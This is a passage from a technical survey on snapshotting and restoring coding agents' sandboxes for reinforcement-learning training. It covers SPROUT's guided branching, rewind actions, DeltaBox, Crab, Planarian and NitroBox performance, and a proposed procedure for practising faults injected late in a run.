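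Their program ranked saved states by simple signs of activity, such as file edits and test runs, so it often returned to code that was plausible but wrong. It also restored the machine without the conversation, so each new agent had to work out what the previous one had been doing. One of these agents used about 190,000 tokens, while a successful fresh attempt needed about 90,000. Restoring the machine did help on a task that Graviet and Shah built around a database. Agents given the existing database solved the task in four of five runs, while those that started over or received only the code changes never solved it.

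### SPROUT: reviewing a failed attempt

SPROUT, a system by Liu and colleagues, restores both the conversation and the disk, and chooses where to return by analyzing the failure. The checkpoints it takes after each turn need to contain only the conversation and the disk, because its agents are not allowed to leave programs running between turns.

Suppose the 60-turn agent changes the format of a function's output at turn 31, builds on that change for the rest of the run and fails two tests at the end. SPROUT then proceeds as follows:

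1. The same model, now prompted as an analyst, reads the transcript together with the verifier's feedback, which includes the failing tests. It writes down why the attempt failed, which work is worth keeping and which turns might be good places to resume.
2. The model, prompted as a reviewer, reads the analyses of all attempts so far and plans up to four branches. For each, it chooses an attempt and a turn to return to, here the end of turn 30, and writes a new turn 31 to replace the old one.
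3. The system restores the disk and the conversation, runs the commands in the new turn and records their real results. The agent then continues by itself.
4. If every branch fails, the model analyses the new failures and plans up to three more.

Liu and colleagues call the written turn a *starting turn*. It contains brief reasoning and tool calls in the agent's own voice, and it must not mention hidden tests or other attempts. They also considered adding a hint as a user message, but agents tended to recite such hints or quote test names from them. If the hint were then removed for training, the agent's replies to it would have no visible cause.

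The table shows the percentage of tasks solved on DeepSWE, a set of 113 long software tasks. For four attempts and for SPROUT, a task counts as solved if any attempt passes.

| Model | One attempt | Four attempts | SPROUT | SPROUT's tokens as a share of four attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 72.3 | 92.0 | 98.2 | 32% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 57.5 | 82.3 | 90.3 | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46.9 | 78.8 | 82.3 | 52% |
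| GPT-5.6 Luna | 42.5 | 68.1 | 85.8 | 46% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.2 | 71.7 | 78.6 | 48% |

SPROUT solved more tasks with about half the tokens or fewer, but its reviewer could see which tests had failed, information that the four independent attempts lacked. Liu and colleagues therefore say these results measure exploration with feedback, not what the agent can do unaided.

Restarting from points chosen by the model's uncertainty, as FR3E does and as the training method Branching Policy Optimization does for agents, solved 71.7% of DeepSWE tasks with Qwen3.8-27B. Four fresh attempts solved the same share and used only slightly more tokens. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, the uncertainty-based method solved 76.4%, compared with 66.3% for four fresh attempts and 89.9% for SPROUT.

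### What restoring the state achieves by itself

In an ablation with GPT-5.6 Luna on DeepSWE, the reviewer still used the verifier's feedback to choose where to return but wrote no starting turn, so the agent continued from the restored state without one. It solved 56 tasks (49.6%), down from 97 (85.8%) with the starting turn. A single attempt solved 48 tasks (42.5%) in the main comparison and 52 (46.0%) in a separate experiment on the number of branches. Restoring a well-chosen state therefore added about four to eight tasks, and the starting turn added another 41.

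Part of that gap may come from the number of branches, since the version without starting turns ran 183 and the full method ran 325. But the version without starting turns also gained only about two to four tasks per hundred branches, against 14 or 15 for the full method. It solved far fewer tasks than four fresh attempts, which solved 68.1% but used about two and a half times as many tokens.

Knowing what went wrong was equally important. When Liu and colleagues told the reviewer only that an attempt had failed, SPROUT solved 53.1% of tasks, even though it still wrote starting turns. Reviewing each failure before planning the next branch also helped. Up to eight branches planned this way solved 91.2% of tasks, while eight branches planned together solved 76.1% and used more tokens.

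This is probably because an agent restored to turn 30 has the same weights and reads the same text as before, so it tends to make the same decision at turn 31. If the mistake began with a misreading at turn 12, that misreading is still in its context. An agent that starts from the beginning may read the code differently.

This is a serious limitation for a trainer who wants to learn from failed runs. If continuations from a restored state nearly always fail, GRPO still gets all-fail groups, though with less compute. It is less of a problem for practising late faults, because a trainer could introduce a server fault into a run that was going well, where the agent would have no earlier mistake to repeat. The ablation did not test that case.

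### Training on the branches

For training, Liu and colleagues run a group of eight attempts at each task. Two of these, the *roots*, start from the beginning, and three branches continue from each root. If at least one root passes, the reviewer picks one turn in each root and the branches continue from there without a starting turn. If both roots fail, the reviewer uses the verifier's feedback to pick the turns and writes a short correction for each. The model then writes a starting turn from each correction, seeing only that correction and the conversation up to the chosen turn. A judge rejects starting turns that reveal information the agent could not have had.

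Branches from the same root share a prefix, which complicates the learning update. If three branches leave a root at the end of turn 50 and every attempt counts in full, the update includes the first 50 turns four times, with a different reward each time. SPROUT avoids this by choosing which turns of each attempt enter the loss, the quantity that training minimizes:

- A root contributes all its turns.
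- If at least one root passed, a branch contributes only the turns after the branch point. The advantages are the usual GRPO ones, calculated over all eight attempts.
- If both roots failed, a successful branch has an advantage of 1 and a failed branch has 0. The first successful branch from each root contributes its whole trajectory, including the turns it inherited. Later successful branches from that root leave out the prefix they share with it.

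Suppose both roots fail and two of the six branches pass, both from the same root. The mean reward is 0.25, so each root has an advantage of −0.58. Training on the root that led to the successful branches makes their shared prefix less likely, but training on the first successful branch makes the same turns more likely, with an advantage of 1. If the two attempts are about equally long, the combined update reinforces the prefix. Under ordinary GRPO, the failed attempt would only have made those turns less likely.

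The training data includes the starting turn as if the agent had written it unaided, but leaves out the review that informed it. The agent should therefore learn to make the correction from what it can normally see. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that these samples do not come from the agent's ordinary behaviour, and describe the objective as distilling guided behaviour into the model.

They trained Qwen3.8-27B on 2,115 software tasks, both this way and with ordinary GRPO using eight full attempts per task. The table gives the percentage of test tasks solved.

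| Test | Before training | GRPO | SPROUT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro v2 Hard (51 tasks) | 62.7 | 74.5 | 84.3 |
| DeepSWE (113 tasks) | 37.2 | 33.6 | 40.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (89 tasks) | 49.4 | 39.3 | 64.0 |

Each training step took 2.28 hours with SPROUT and 3.77 hours with GRPO, because SPROUT's branches did not have to repeat their prefixes. This time saving is the clearest benefit of the resets themselves, while the higher scores are harder to attribute. On Terminal-Bench, about 10 of the 25 points between the two methods arose because GRPO made the model worse than it was before training. On DeepSWE, the gain over the untrained model is about four tasks, which could be chance. SPROUT's training also used the verifier's detailed feedback, which GRPO's did not, and the ablations cover only the collection of successful attempts. Restoration without guidance achieved little in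 those ablations, so much of the improvement in training may come from the starting turns.

### Agents that can rewind while working

In SPROUT, only the trainer can restore a state. Once trained, the agent works forward from turn 1 and cannot go back to undo its mistakes. Other systems let the agent go back during a task, which changes both what it needs to learn and what its scores mean.

In *AgentRewind*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the agent an extra action that returns both its conversation and its working files to an earlier checkpoint. Before going back, the agent writes a note on what it has learned, and the system adds this note to the restored conversation. They tested this on 82 engineering tasks, each with a hidden checklist. Whenever the agent submitted its work, it was told the first requirement it had not met. With GPT-5.4, agents that could only continue solved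 62.2% of tasks, and agents that could rewind solved 87.8%.

In one of these tasks, the agent had to repair a software library and catalogue a set of image files, six of them deliberately damaged. It ran the cataloguing program with the wrong setting, which overwrote the damaged files with valid ones. An agent that could only continue from that point never recovered the original contents. Agents that started over recovered the files but lost the finished repairs, and all 26 restarts failed. The agent with AgentRewind went back to just before the mistake, kept the repairs and completed the task.

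Without the note, the success rate fell to 51.2%, lower than for agents that could not rewind at all. Restoring the conversation but not the files gave an even lower rate, 43.9%. The 51.2% result agrees with the SPROUT ablation, where going back also helped only when the agent kept some knowledge of the failure.

Agents may also need training to use a rewind action well. In *Travel Back to Move Forward*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave 4-billion-parameter models a rewind action in four text-based environments. In Minesweeper, a model trained with ordinary GRPO scored 51.6% with the action and 54.6% without it. Their method, ReTRAIL, trains the model both to continue from restored states and to write useful notes. It rewards a note by how much more progress the agent makes after going back than it made on the abandoned branch. Being able to rewind within a single attempt raised the scores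 of models trained this way by 1.3 to 10.9 points.

Without the rewind action, the ReTRAIL model performed about as well as the best of the other trained models. It was slightly ahead in three environments and 2.3 points behind in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Most of its gains therefore depended on being able to rewind during use. A reset that only the trainer controls is worthwhile only if it improves how the agent performs when it can't reset.

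Rewinding also has limits outside a test environment. AgentRewind restores files in the working directory, but it cannot take back a network request or undo a change in an external service. *Learning to Explore* (2026) trains agents to reverse a step through ordinary actions. This requires no saved states but works only when an action that reverses the step exists. Neither approach removes a fault outside the agent's control. If the package server fails at turn 50, the agent can go back to turn 49 and undo its own bad edits, but the server will still be down when the agent tries again.

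## Saving and restoring an agent's sandbox

An Atari emulator can save an entire game in one small file, which is why Go-Explore could return to any state it had found. A coding agent works in a *sandbox*, an isolated container or virtual machine with its own files and running programs, and parts of the sandbox's state are easy to overlook when saving it. An incomplete snapshot will often still load, but the agent then continues from a state that never occurred in the original run.

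### What a snapshot has to contain

Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Belayer*, a system for recovering training runs from crashes, divide the state after action k into three parts:

Pₖ = (Lₖ, Fₖ, Rₖ)

The state to restore consists of the logged context, the file system, and the runtime state (the running processes and their memory). A conversation log supplies only the context. A Git commit supplies only part of the file system, because it can miss untracked files, build products and installed packages.

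Tools also keep counters, and so does the *harness*, the program that passes the agent's commands to the sandbox. If the harness restarts its turn count at zero, an agent restored to turn 50 of 60 gets 60 more turns instead of 10. If a simulated server is meant to fail on its third request, the snapshot has to include how many requests it has already received. These counters are part of R when the program that keeps them runs inside the sandbox. Otherwise the trainer has to save them separately.

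Suppose a trainer restores the 60-turn agent's conversation and source code at turn 50 but puts them in a fresh container. The agent runs the tests, and they fail because a package is missing, although the conversation shows that the agent installed it at turn 12. The agent tries to install it again, but the package server is down, because that is the fault the trainer wanted it to practise. The agent could have finished the original run with the packages it already had, but it cannot finish this one, and training penalizes whatever it tries. A deployed agent would not meet this error, because its packages do not disappear between turns.

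Models tend to take such errors at face value. When Zhou and colleagues injected an out-of-memory error into the sandbox's infrastructure, the error reached the model as ordinary tool output. The model treated it as a memory problem in the task, changed its next action and did not find the real bug.

In *Crab*, Wu, Chang and colleagues (2026) measured how often incomplete restoration ruins a run. They crashed the sandbox once at a random point in each task, restored part of the state and replayed the rest of a recorded successful run. On Terminal-Bench, 8% to 13% of runs still succeeded when only the conversation was restored, depending on the agent, and 28% to 42% succeeded when the files were restored too. On SWE-bench, a collection of bugs from real software projects, every run succeeded with the conversation and files restored, because those runs rarely depend on programs left running.

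Unlike a recording, a live model can adapt to missing state. In a separate test on 50 Terminal-Bench tasks, a live model succeeded in 28% of cases with only the conversation restored and 34% with both the conversation and files restored. It repaired some of the damage, but training from these states would mostly give it practice at repairing bad snapshots.

### Replay, layers, memory dumps and virtual machines

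A trainer without a snapshot can replay the recorded commands in a fresh sandbox, but this takes longer the more commands there are, and the results may differ, for example because the package server now offers a newer version. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports that this method took an average of 14.2 seconds per restore. About half of that time went to repeating commands, and most of the rest to restarting the agent's program and reloading its data.

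Replay can also fill the gaps between snapshots. *BunshinRL* (Huang, Srivatsa and colleagues, 2026) saves only some states. To restore an unsaved state, it starts from the nearest earlier snapshot and reruns the few commands that followed, while the model is writing its next message.

*Copy-on-write* reduces the storage needed to save files. Several copies of a file system share the same data until one of them is changed, and the system then duplicates only the part being changed. If 16 continuations share a 2 GB sandbox and each changes 1 MB, they need about 2 GB in total instead of 32 GB.

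Many sandboxes do this with layers. The original files are in read-only layers at the bottom, and the agent's changes go into a writable layer on top. To take a snapshot, the system freezes the top layer and adds an empty one above it. To restore the snapshot, it drops the layers added since. Wu and colleagues used ZFS, a file system with built-in copy-on-write, and each snapshot took at most 22 milliseconds even when many sandboxes were saving at once. But these methods save only files. That is enough for Liu and colleagues' SPROUT because its agents leave no programs running between turns.

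Many systems save running programs with CRIU (Checkpoint/Restore In Userspace), a Linux tool that freezes a group of processes and writes their memory, open files and other details to disk. Saving takes longer when there is more memory to write. In tests by Wu and colleagues, 16 simultaneous saves of 128 MB each took 1.3 seconds, and 64 saves of 1 GB each took 47 seconds.

A process's external connections are also difficult for CRIU to handle. *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026) uses CRIU to branch browser sessions, and closes existing network connections during a restore so that each branch can open its own.

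Terminals cause similar trouble because a shell's working directory, variables and background jobs survive only if its terminal does too, according to DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University. The group ran the same tree search on Terminal-Bench with several kinds of snapshot. Saving only files worked about as well as making 20 independent attempts. Saving files and memory without the terminal did worse, partly because the missing terminal confused the agent and partly because each save took longer. The group's own tool, Waypoint, which also saves the terminal, did best.

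A virtual-machine snapshot saves the whole machine's memory, including the operating system's, so terminals and background services need no special treatment. But it also copies a lot of memory unrelated to the task, and the disk may need a separate snapshot. Huang and colleagues chose containers for their web and desktop tasks because virtual machines use more memory. They note that virtual machines may still be better for tasks that need administrator privileges, such as running containers inside the sandbox.

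### DeltaBox

Dong and colleagues found that little changes from one step to the next. In tree searches on SWE-bench, an average step changed 12.2% of the process memory and about 0.005% of the file system. They designed DeltaBox, which first appeared in May 2026, to save only these changes. The figures here come from the conference version of November 2026. DeltaBox works as follows:

1. When an action has finished, the program that carries out the agent's actions makes a frozen copy of itself. The copy shares the program's memory through copy-on-write.
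2. DeltaBox freezes the top layer of the file system and adds a new one, without closing any open files.
3. CRIU writes the changed memory to disk in the background, as a backup.
4. To restore the state, DeltaBox stops the current program, switches back to the old layers and starts a new program from the frozen copy. If it has already deleted the frozen copy to free memory, it loads the CRIU backup.

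Saving takes 10.83 milliseconds on average and doesn't delay the agent, because it happens while the model writes its next message. Restoring takes 1.86 milliseconds from the frozen copy and 9.29 milliseconds from the backup. The table compares these times with those of other methods on the same recorded searches. Firecracker is software for running small virtual machines, and CubeSandbox and E2B are sandbox systems that save whole virtual machines.

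| Method | Saving (ms) | Restoring (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Copied files and replayed commands | 313 | 14,221 |
| Firecracker with disk snapshots | 648 | 2,568 |
| CRIU with copied files | 568 | 610 |
| CubeSandbox | 840 | 644 |
| E2B | 1,072 | 425 |
| DeltaBox | 10.8 | 1.9 |

DeltaBox can't use its fastest path if the program has other threads or child processes running when DeltaBox saves it, and has to rely on the CRIU backup instead. DeltaBox also restores files only in the task directory it manages, and all branches share the rest of the machine. In the 60-turn example, the trainer would have to make sure the agent's packages go into that directory, or a package installed in one continuation could appear in another.

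DeltaBox can start up to 64 copies of one state, taking 0.55 to 5.1 milliseconds each. Dong and colleagues calculate that this would keep the GPUs busy for 95% to 97% of a training step, compared with 66% to 67% for E2B and 47% to 57% for CubeSandbox. However, their figures imply that the model spent less than four seconds generating text in each step. Ten turns of a coding task take much longer, so sandbox creation would affect GPU use less.

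### Crab, Planarian and NitroBox

Crab, a system that Wu and colleagues published in April 2026, saves time by skipping unnecessary snapshots. It monitors which files and processes each turn changes, then saves the files, the processes, both or neither. Between 70% and 87% of turns needed no snapshot, often because the agent had only read something. Crab missed no changes in the 2,063 turns that the researchers labelled by hand. Every task recovered from its crash, and the typical task took at most 1.9% longer than it did without a crash. Saving everything after every turn was also reliable, but with 96 sandboxes on one machine it made tasks take up to 3.78 times as long.

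*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves files with ZFS and processes with CRIU, and can also undo changes to a remote database. In the first snapshot after a restore, CRIU normally has to save all of a process's memory again. Planarian saves only the changes, which made that snapshot 11 times faster for a process with 8 GB of memory.

*NitroBox* mainly speeds up creating, cleaning and deleting sandboxes. It restores a sandbox's original files 24.6 times faster than Docker, the standard container software. Replacing Docker with NitroBox cut the time to train a 32-billion-parameter coding model with GRPO from 40.6 hours to 28.4. This result shows how much time ordinary training loses to sandbox management, but doesn't measure the benefit of starting partway through a task. NitroBox also supports starting partway through, with some limits. Ordinary snapshots contain only files, and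 saving processes requires a separate CRIU function with administrator rights, according to the software package's page, *Lightweight Linux namespace sandbox with persistent shell and instant reset*.

| System | What it saves | Reported speed | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaBox | Files in the task directory, the agent's program and its memory | 10.8 ms to save, 1.9 ms to restore | Tree search on SWE-bench, copying one state for training |
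| Crab | Files, processes or both, depending on what changed | Median of 0.1 s to save; 0.71 s to save and restore on slower storage | Crash recovery on Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench, branching rollouts |
| Planarian | Files, processes and a record of database changes | 1–3% added to task time | Command-line, software-operations and database tasks, games |
| NitroBox | Files, and optionally processes | 16 ms to return to the original files | GRPO training, Terminal-Bench |

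The researchers used different machines and tasks, so small differences in speed mean little. They also measured speed more thoroughly than how closely a restored state matches the original. *Branching Policy Optimization* (2026) assumes that the two behave identically. *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* compares screens and task results before and after a restore, but acknowledges that this cannot prove the two states are equivalent.

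Zhou and colleagues ran the strictest test. They interrupted 593 runs at random moments, recovered them and compared the final files and program state with those of an uninterrupted run. All 593 matched. However, the runs were artificial sequences of only six actions, and the test provides little evidence about browsers or package servers. A trainer could run a simpler check by restoring a sample of late states without any fault and comparing the agent's success rate with its rate in uninterrupted runs. A lower rate after restoring would suggest that the snapshots are missing something.

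### 960 turns or 210

Suppose a trainer wants 16 continuations from turn 50 of a 60-turn task, and every run reaches turn 50. Running all 16 from the beginning takes 16 × 60 = 960 turns. With a snapshot, the trainer runs the first 50 turns once and each continuation adds 10, for a total of 50 + 16 × 10 = 210 turns, or 78% fewer.

Wu and colleagues measured a smaller saving of this kind. When Crab started one to five extra branches from a random point in each trajectory, token use fell by 40% to 64%. Starting near the end and running more branches should save more, because more work is shared.

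Restoring takes little time compared with running 750 turns. In the Terminal-Bench runs that Wu and colleagues recorded, the median turn took 3.34 seconds, so 750 turns would take about 42 minutes of total running time. Sixteen restores would take about 7 seconds with E2B and 0.03 seconds with DeltaBox. Sixteen replays would take less than four minutes at the 14.2 seconds each took in the DeltaBox tests, but those searches went at most 15 steps deep, and replaying 50 turns would take longer. Restoring in milliseconds is valuable for tree search, which may go back after nearly every step, but a complete snapshot matters more for practising late faults.

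*RippleCP* (2026) describes snapshots that, on average, take 4.38 seconds to save and 9.69 seconds to restore, and occupy 14 MB after compression. That would be fast enough here, but the snapshots leave out running processes and virtual environments (the folders where Python packages are often installed). An agent restored this way could run into the missing-package error unless the trainer rebuilt those folders.

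The trainer also needs enough memory to run the continuations side by side. Huang and colleagues made 16 copies of a desktop sandbox. The original and its copies used 17.8 GB in total when CRIU gave each copy its own memory, and 10.0 GB when the copies shared the memory they had not changed.

Disk speed matters if the trainer doesn't know in advance which turn to return to and saves a snapshot after every action. In tests with occasional crashes, saving this often made rollouts take 277% longer on a hard disk and 12.5% longer on a solid-state drive. Saving only when the expected benefit exceeded the delay reduced the slowdowns to 21.6% and 2.1%.

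### Processing the first 50 turns again

Restoring the sandbox doesn't restore the model's internal computation. Before the model can write turn 51, it has to process the text of the first 50 turns. If each turn adds 800 tokens, this prefix is 40,000 tokens long, and each continuation adds 8,000 more.

For every token it processes, the model calculates sets of numbers called keys and values, which it uses when it writes later tokens. The software that runs the model stores them in a *KV cache* so that it doesn't have to recalculate them for each new token. If all 16 continuations start from the same text and the same weights, they can share one cache. The model then processes the prefix once instead of 16 times, which is 40,000 tokens instead of 640,000. The cache has to stay in GPU memory while the continuations run.

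A weight update makes the cache stale because the old weights produced its keys and values. If the new model continued from it, the result would be a mixture of the two models, and the probabilities used in training would be wrong. The trainer therefore has to discard the cache and process the prefix again. Continuations that run between the same two updates can share that work, but if the trainer uses the same snapshot once after each of 16 updates, the model has to process the prefix 16 times.

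The saved files remain valid after a weight update because they do not depend on the weights. *InfiX-V1* (2026), a report on training a language model, describes suspending unfinished rollouts together with their sandboxes and resuming them after the update. Zhou and colleagues rebuilt the KV cache from logged text after a crash and found the overhead relatively small, but they measured it with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics. It would be higher for a large model with a 40,000-token prefix.

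Weight updates can also make saved sandboxes less useful. Huang and colleagues' system reuses them when an agent repeats an earlier sequence of commands, and also runs commands it predicts the agent will choose next. The share of commands whose results were already available or being computed rose from 40% in the first pass through the tasks to 65% by the third. It fell in the fifth, when the updated model began to choose new commands. A trainer who restores a chosen state avoids this problem, because the agent doesn't have to repeat the commands that led to it.

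Restoring a snapshot doesn't always reduce the computation needed for the learning update. To adjust the weights, the training software processes each trajectory again, including the prefix. It must do this even if the loss excludes the prefix, because the probability of each later token depends on the text before it. If the software handles the 16 trajectories separately, it processes 16 × 48,000 = 768,000 tokens, as many as for 16 full runs. If it can process the shared prefix once, the total falls to 40,000 + 16 × 8,000 = 168,000 tokens, the same 78% reduction as in the number of turns.

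### What a snapshot cannot undo

A snapshot covers only what is inside the sandbox. If the agent adds an order to a company's database outside the sandbox at turn 30 and the trainer then restores the snapshot from turn 20, the order is still there. If 16 continuations from the same snapshot each email the same customer, the customer gets 16 emails.

Zhou and colleagues block all changes outside the container, so a restore has none to undo. After a restore, DeltaBox can repeat harmless requests such as package downloads, but it cannot undo a change to a remote database. Huang and colleagues close outside connections whenever they copy a sandbox, because several copies cannot safely share one client's connection to a remote server.

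Credentials can expire between saving a sandbox and restoring it. Suppose the agent logs in to a service at turn 5 and receives a credential valid for an hour. If the trainer restores turn 50 the next day, the credential has expired, and the agent has to deal with a login error as well as the fault it was meant to practise. Setting the sandbox's clock back doesn't help, because the service uses its own clock. *InfiX-V1* pauses a task's time-limit clock while a rollout is suspended, but this doesn't affect clocks elsewhere. The trainer would have to renew the credential before the agent continues.

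For databases, one solution is a *transaction*, a group of changes that the database either applies together or cancels together. The trainer can let the agent work inside a transaction and cancel it at the end. Canceling is no longer possible once the changes are final, and it cannot unsend a message the agent has already sent.

Planarian instead uses *compensating actions*, which reverse earlier changes. It places a program between the agent and the database. Before the agent changes or deletes a row, this program saves the original. After the agent adds a row, the program records which one. To return to an earlier state, it puts back the saved rows and deletes the added ones, starting with the most recent change. In 50 database tasks, saving after every request and rolling back the sandbox and database added 3% to the total time.

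The method relies on nobody else changing the same data. It also rejects any request it has no way to reverse, so an agent in training may see refusals that it would not see once deployed. It cannot support 16 continuations at once, because they would all be changing the same database. Planarian therefore cuts off a copied sandbox from the database unless the database can create separate branches. Without branches, the trainer has to run the continuations one after another and undo the changes after each one.

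Simulated services avoid most of these difficulties because they can run inside the sandbox and be saved in the snapshot. In one set of experiments by Huang and colleagues, an online shop and its database ran in the same container as the agent's browser, so every copy of the sandbox had its own shop. A simulated package server would likewise give each of the 16 continuations its own server, which the trainer could shut down at turn 50 without affecting anyone else. But it would offer only the packages and produce only the errors that its developers had included.

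## Placing a fault at a restored late state

Trainers already teach agents to handle faults by adding faults to training tasks, but these tasks are mostly short, and many of the faults come early. With snapshots, a trainer could choose a late state, restore it, and add the fault there.

### How agents train on faults now

The most direct approach is to train the agent on examples of recovery. Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025), in *PALADIN*, cut recorded attempts at tool-use tasks at the first error and had GPT-5 write continuations in which the agent retries, corrects its request, switches tools or stops with an explanation. The team fine-tuned several open models on about 50,000 trajectories, a fifth of them free of errors. When an error occurs in use, the system also gives the agent the most similar case from a list of more than 55 worked cases.

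On the team's own test, a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model recovered from 24% of failures before training and 90% after. Without the list, the trained model recovered from 61%, so training and lookup both helped. GPT-5 wrote the recoveries, simulated the tools and graded the results, so the test may favour an agent that has learned to imitate GPT-5's outputs.

PALADIN's injector lets the trainer set the turn at which an error occurs, but Vuddanti and colleagues report their main results by model and test, not by turn. There was little room for late faults anyway, because the trained Gemma model needed only about three steps per task, judging by its efficiency score (one divided by the average number of steps).

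In one version of the method in *Agentic-DPO* (2026), the trainer inserts a wrong tool call and its correction before a randomly chosen step of an expert's run. The mistake can fall late in the run, but it exists only in the recorded text and does not change the right next action.

Reinforcement learning lets the agent try its own repairs. *Learning to Act under Noise* (Chen, Cai et al., 2026) describes NoisyAgent, which runs 64 rollouts of each task and disturbs some of them. A second model makes the simulated user vague or inconsistent, or introduces errors, gaps, false information or irrelevant detail into tool results. Training begins without noise. Whenever the success rate in noisy rollouts comes within 5 percentage points of the rate in clean ones, the trainer makes the noise harder and raises the share of noisy rollouts, up to half.

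On food-delivery tasks with noise, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved 21.5% after training with NoisyAgent and 16.0% after the same training without noise. Most of the gain depended on keeping some rollouts clean. When the trainer disturbed every rollout, the model solved 13.3%, barely more than the 11.8% it had solved before any training. Gradually increasing the difficulty of the noise contributed much less, since noise of fixed difficulty gave 20.0%. NoisyAgent disturbs tool results at random points rather than at a particular stage of the task.

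A random fault may also clear before the agent's next call, in which case careless retrying looks like good judgement. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BENCH2ROBUST*, therefore decide in advance which response each rollout requires:

- *Retry:* the original tool has only temporary faults, so the agent can keep using it.
- *Switch:* one tool is unavailable for the whole rollout, and the agent has to use an equivalent one.
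- *Stop:* every workable route is closed, and the agent should hand the task over.

Each call to an available tool also has a 40% chance of a random fault. Six kinds of fault produce an error message, such as a timeout, and three return incomplete, outdated or wrong data with no error message.

The team trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on customer-service tasks for an online shop. Training raised its success rate on new tasks with faults from 20.1% to 26.4%. The untrained model reached 36.9% when its prompt listed each tool's past recovery rates, possible replacements and some rules for recovering. The trained model reached 40.8% with the same kind of prompt, so the added information helped more than the training. The figures come from one training run per model.

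Bench2Robust controls which response is right, but not when the agent has to give it. An unavailable tool fails whenever the agent first calls it, and a random fault can affect any call until the rollout reaches its limit.

### Most injected faults come early

That limit is five random faults per rollout. At a 40% chance of a fault per call, the agent reaches it after an average of 5 / 0.4 = 12.5 calls. A second rule allows at most two random faults in a row on the same tool, which delays the limit by less than one call on average. Rollouts in Bench2Robust last about 10 to 13 steps, so the faults can occur at almost any step.

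In a 60-call task, the same settings would leave most late calls untouched. Ignoring the second rule, call n can fail only if fewer than five of the calls before it have failed:

P(fault at call n) = 0.4 × P(fewer than 5 faults in the first n − 1 calls)

| Call | Chance of a random fault |
|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 40% |
| 10 | 29% |
| 20 | 2.8% |
| 30 | 0.09% |
| 50 | about 1 in 4 million |

About 99% of the faults would fall in the first 20 calls. The bias toward early calls would be even stronger in the first two stages of the curriculum, because they allow only two faults and the agent reaches that limit after five calls on average.

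Removing the limit would not help much, because a 60-call run would then contain about 24 faults, and few runs would reach the end. A lower rate works better. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues also tested their agents with faults in 5% of calls, which would give a 60-call run about three faults, spread almost evenly across it. But the agent would still have to get through the first 50 turns to practise on late faults.

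Tests of fault handling often place faults early too. *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) added twelve kinds of obstacle to software repair tasks limited to 80 rounds. One is a temporary sandbox fault that rejects two requests and then clears. In all 1,632 runs with this fault, the rejections came at rounds 4 and 5. Another obstacle permanently shuts the agent out of the sandbox after its first successful shell command.

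Agents that met a fault this early had plenty of time left, and many used it badly. Six of the obstacles required outside help, and the agents typically had enough evidence to know this after 7.5 rounds. They then made an average of 38.9 more tool calls, and about a third of the runs continued to the limit. Giving the agents a tool for requesting human help cut that share to 6.7%. However, in ten runs the agent then requested help with the temporary fault, which would have cleared by itself, and all ten runs failed. At turn 50 of 60, an agent has no room for 39 more calls, so these figures do not measure how it would handle a late fault.

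One of the twelve obstacles can come later because the agent loses the sandbox only after it has changed the source code. The fault's timing therefore depends on the agent's progress rather than the turn number. A trainer could also choose late states by progress, since two runs may reach the same stage of a task at different turns.

### A procedure for late faults

A trainer could give an agent practice with late faults by combining fault injection, snapshots, and a starting point that moves backward as the agent improves. Each part has been published, but no published system appears to combine all three, and nobody appears to have tested the full procedure below.

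*SimPT* (2026), a method for training robots, may be the closest related work. When a robot fails a task, *SimPT* restores the snapshot from the most advanced stage the robot reached and has a scripted expert finish from there. If the expert fails, the system tries an earlier stage. Successful recoveries become training data. The method works backward through saved states, but it starts from the robot's own failures, and the expert makes the repairs.

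For the coding agent, the procedure would be:

1. Run the agent from turn 1 without the fault and save a snapshot after every turn.
2. Choose a depth. In the record of the run, find a late call that the fault would affect and take the snapshot from just before it. If the agent requests a package at turn 51, this is the end of turn 50.
3. Restore the snapshot and check it before the model acts.
4. Run several continuations without the fault and measure how often they succeed.
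5. Restore the same snapshot, switch the fault on and run the same number of continuations.
6. Keep the state for training if the agent usually succeeds without the fault and sometimes succeeds with it.
7. Train on the kept states, then choose the next positions according to how often the agent now succeeds.

The check in step 3 can follow *SecondChance* (2026), a test of how agents recover from errors. It restores the state afresh for every continuation and, before continuing, compares tool outputs, database values and hashes (short fingerprints of the data) with the recorded ones. A trainer who replays commands instead of loading a snapshot needs the same check. *Lost in Recovery* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer through its screen, rebuilds states by replaying the agent's actions, and retries up to three times when the replay drifts from the original run, for example because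 a window opens late.

Step 4 separates hard faults from hard states. He, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SSCBench*, run a task with a fault only if the same agent has first solved it without one. For training, a single success is weak evidence, because an agent that succeeds from a state only 30% of the time will still sometimes pass on its first try. Eight continuations of each kind give a better picture:

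| Successes without the fault | Successes with the fault | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 | The agent can sometimes repair the fault | Keep the state |
| 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | The agent handles the fault already or never meets it | Use a harder fault or another position |
| 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 | The repair is too hard, or there is no time for it | Use an easier fault or allow more turns |
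| 2 of 8 | 1 of 8 | The state is hard even without the fault | Choose another state |

Even eight runs give only a rough estimate of the success rate. An agent with a true rate of 50% will succeed at most twice or at least six times in 29% of groups of eight runs. The limits for keeping a state should therefore be wide, such as the 10% to 90% range that Florensa and colleagues used for their robots.

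Half of the 16 continuations contain no fault, but they can still be used for training, since NoisyAgent and Bench2Robust both train on clean rollouts as well as noisy ones. NoisyAgent compares clean and noisy rollouts only within their own groups, while Bench2Robust calculates advantages over all 16 rollouts together.

The trainer should also record whether each continuation encountered the fault. An agent restored to turn 50 may decide that it doesn't need the package, and if it then succeeds, the trainer learns nothing about how it handles a dead server.

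### Faults that the agent can discover and answer

Unlike a timeout, a wrong value gives no sign that something has failed. He et al. therefore use a false value only if the agent could discover the error through its normal tools before first relying on that value. They check this separately for each state, with the same history, permissions and fault settings that the agent will have.

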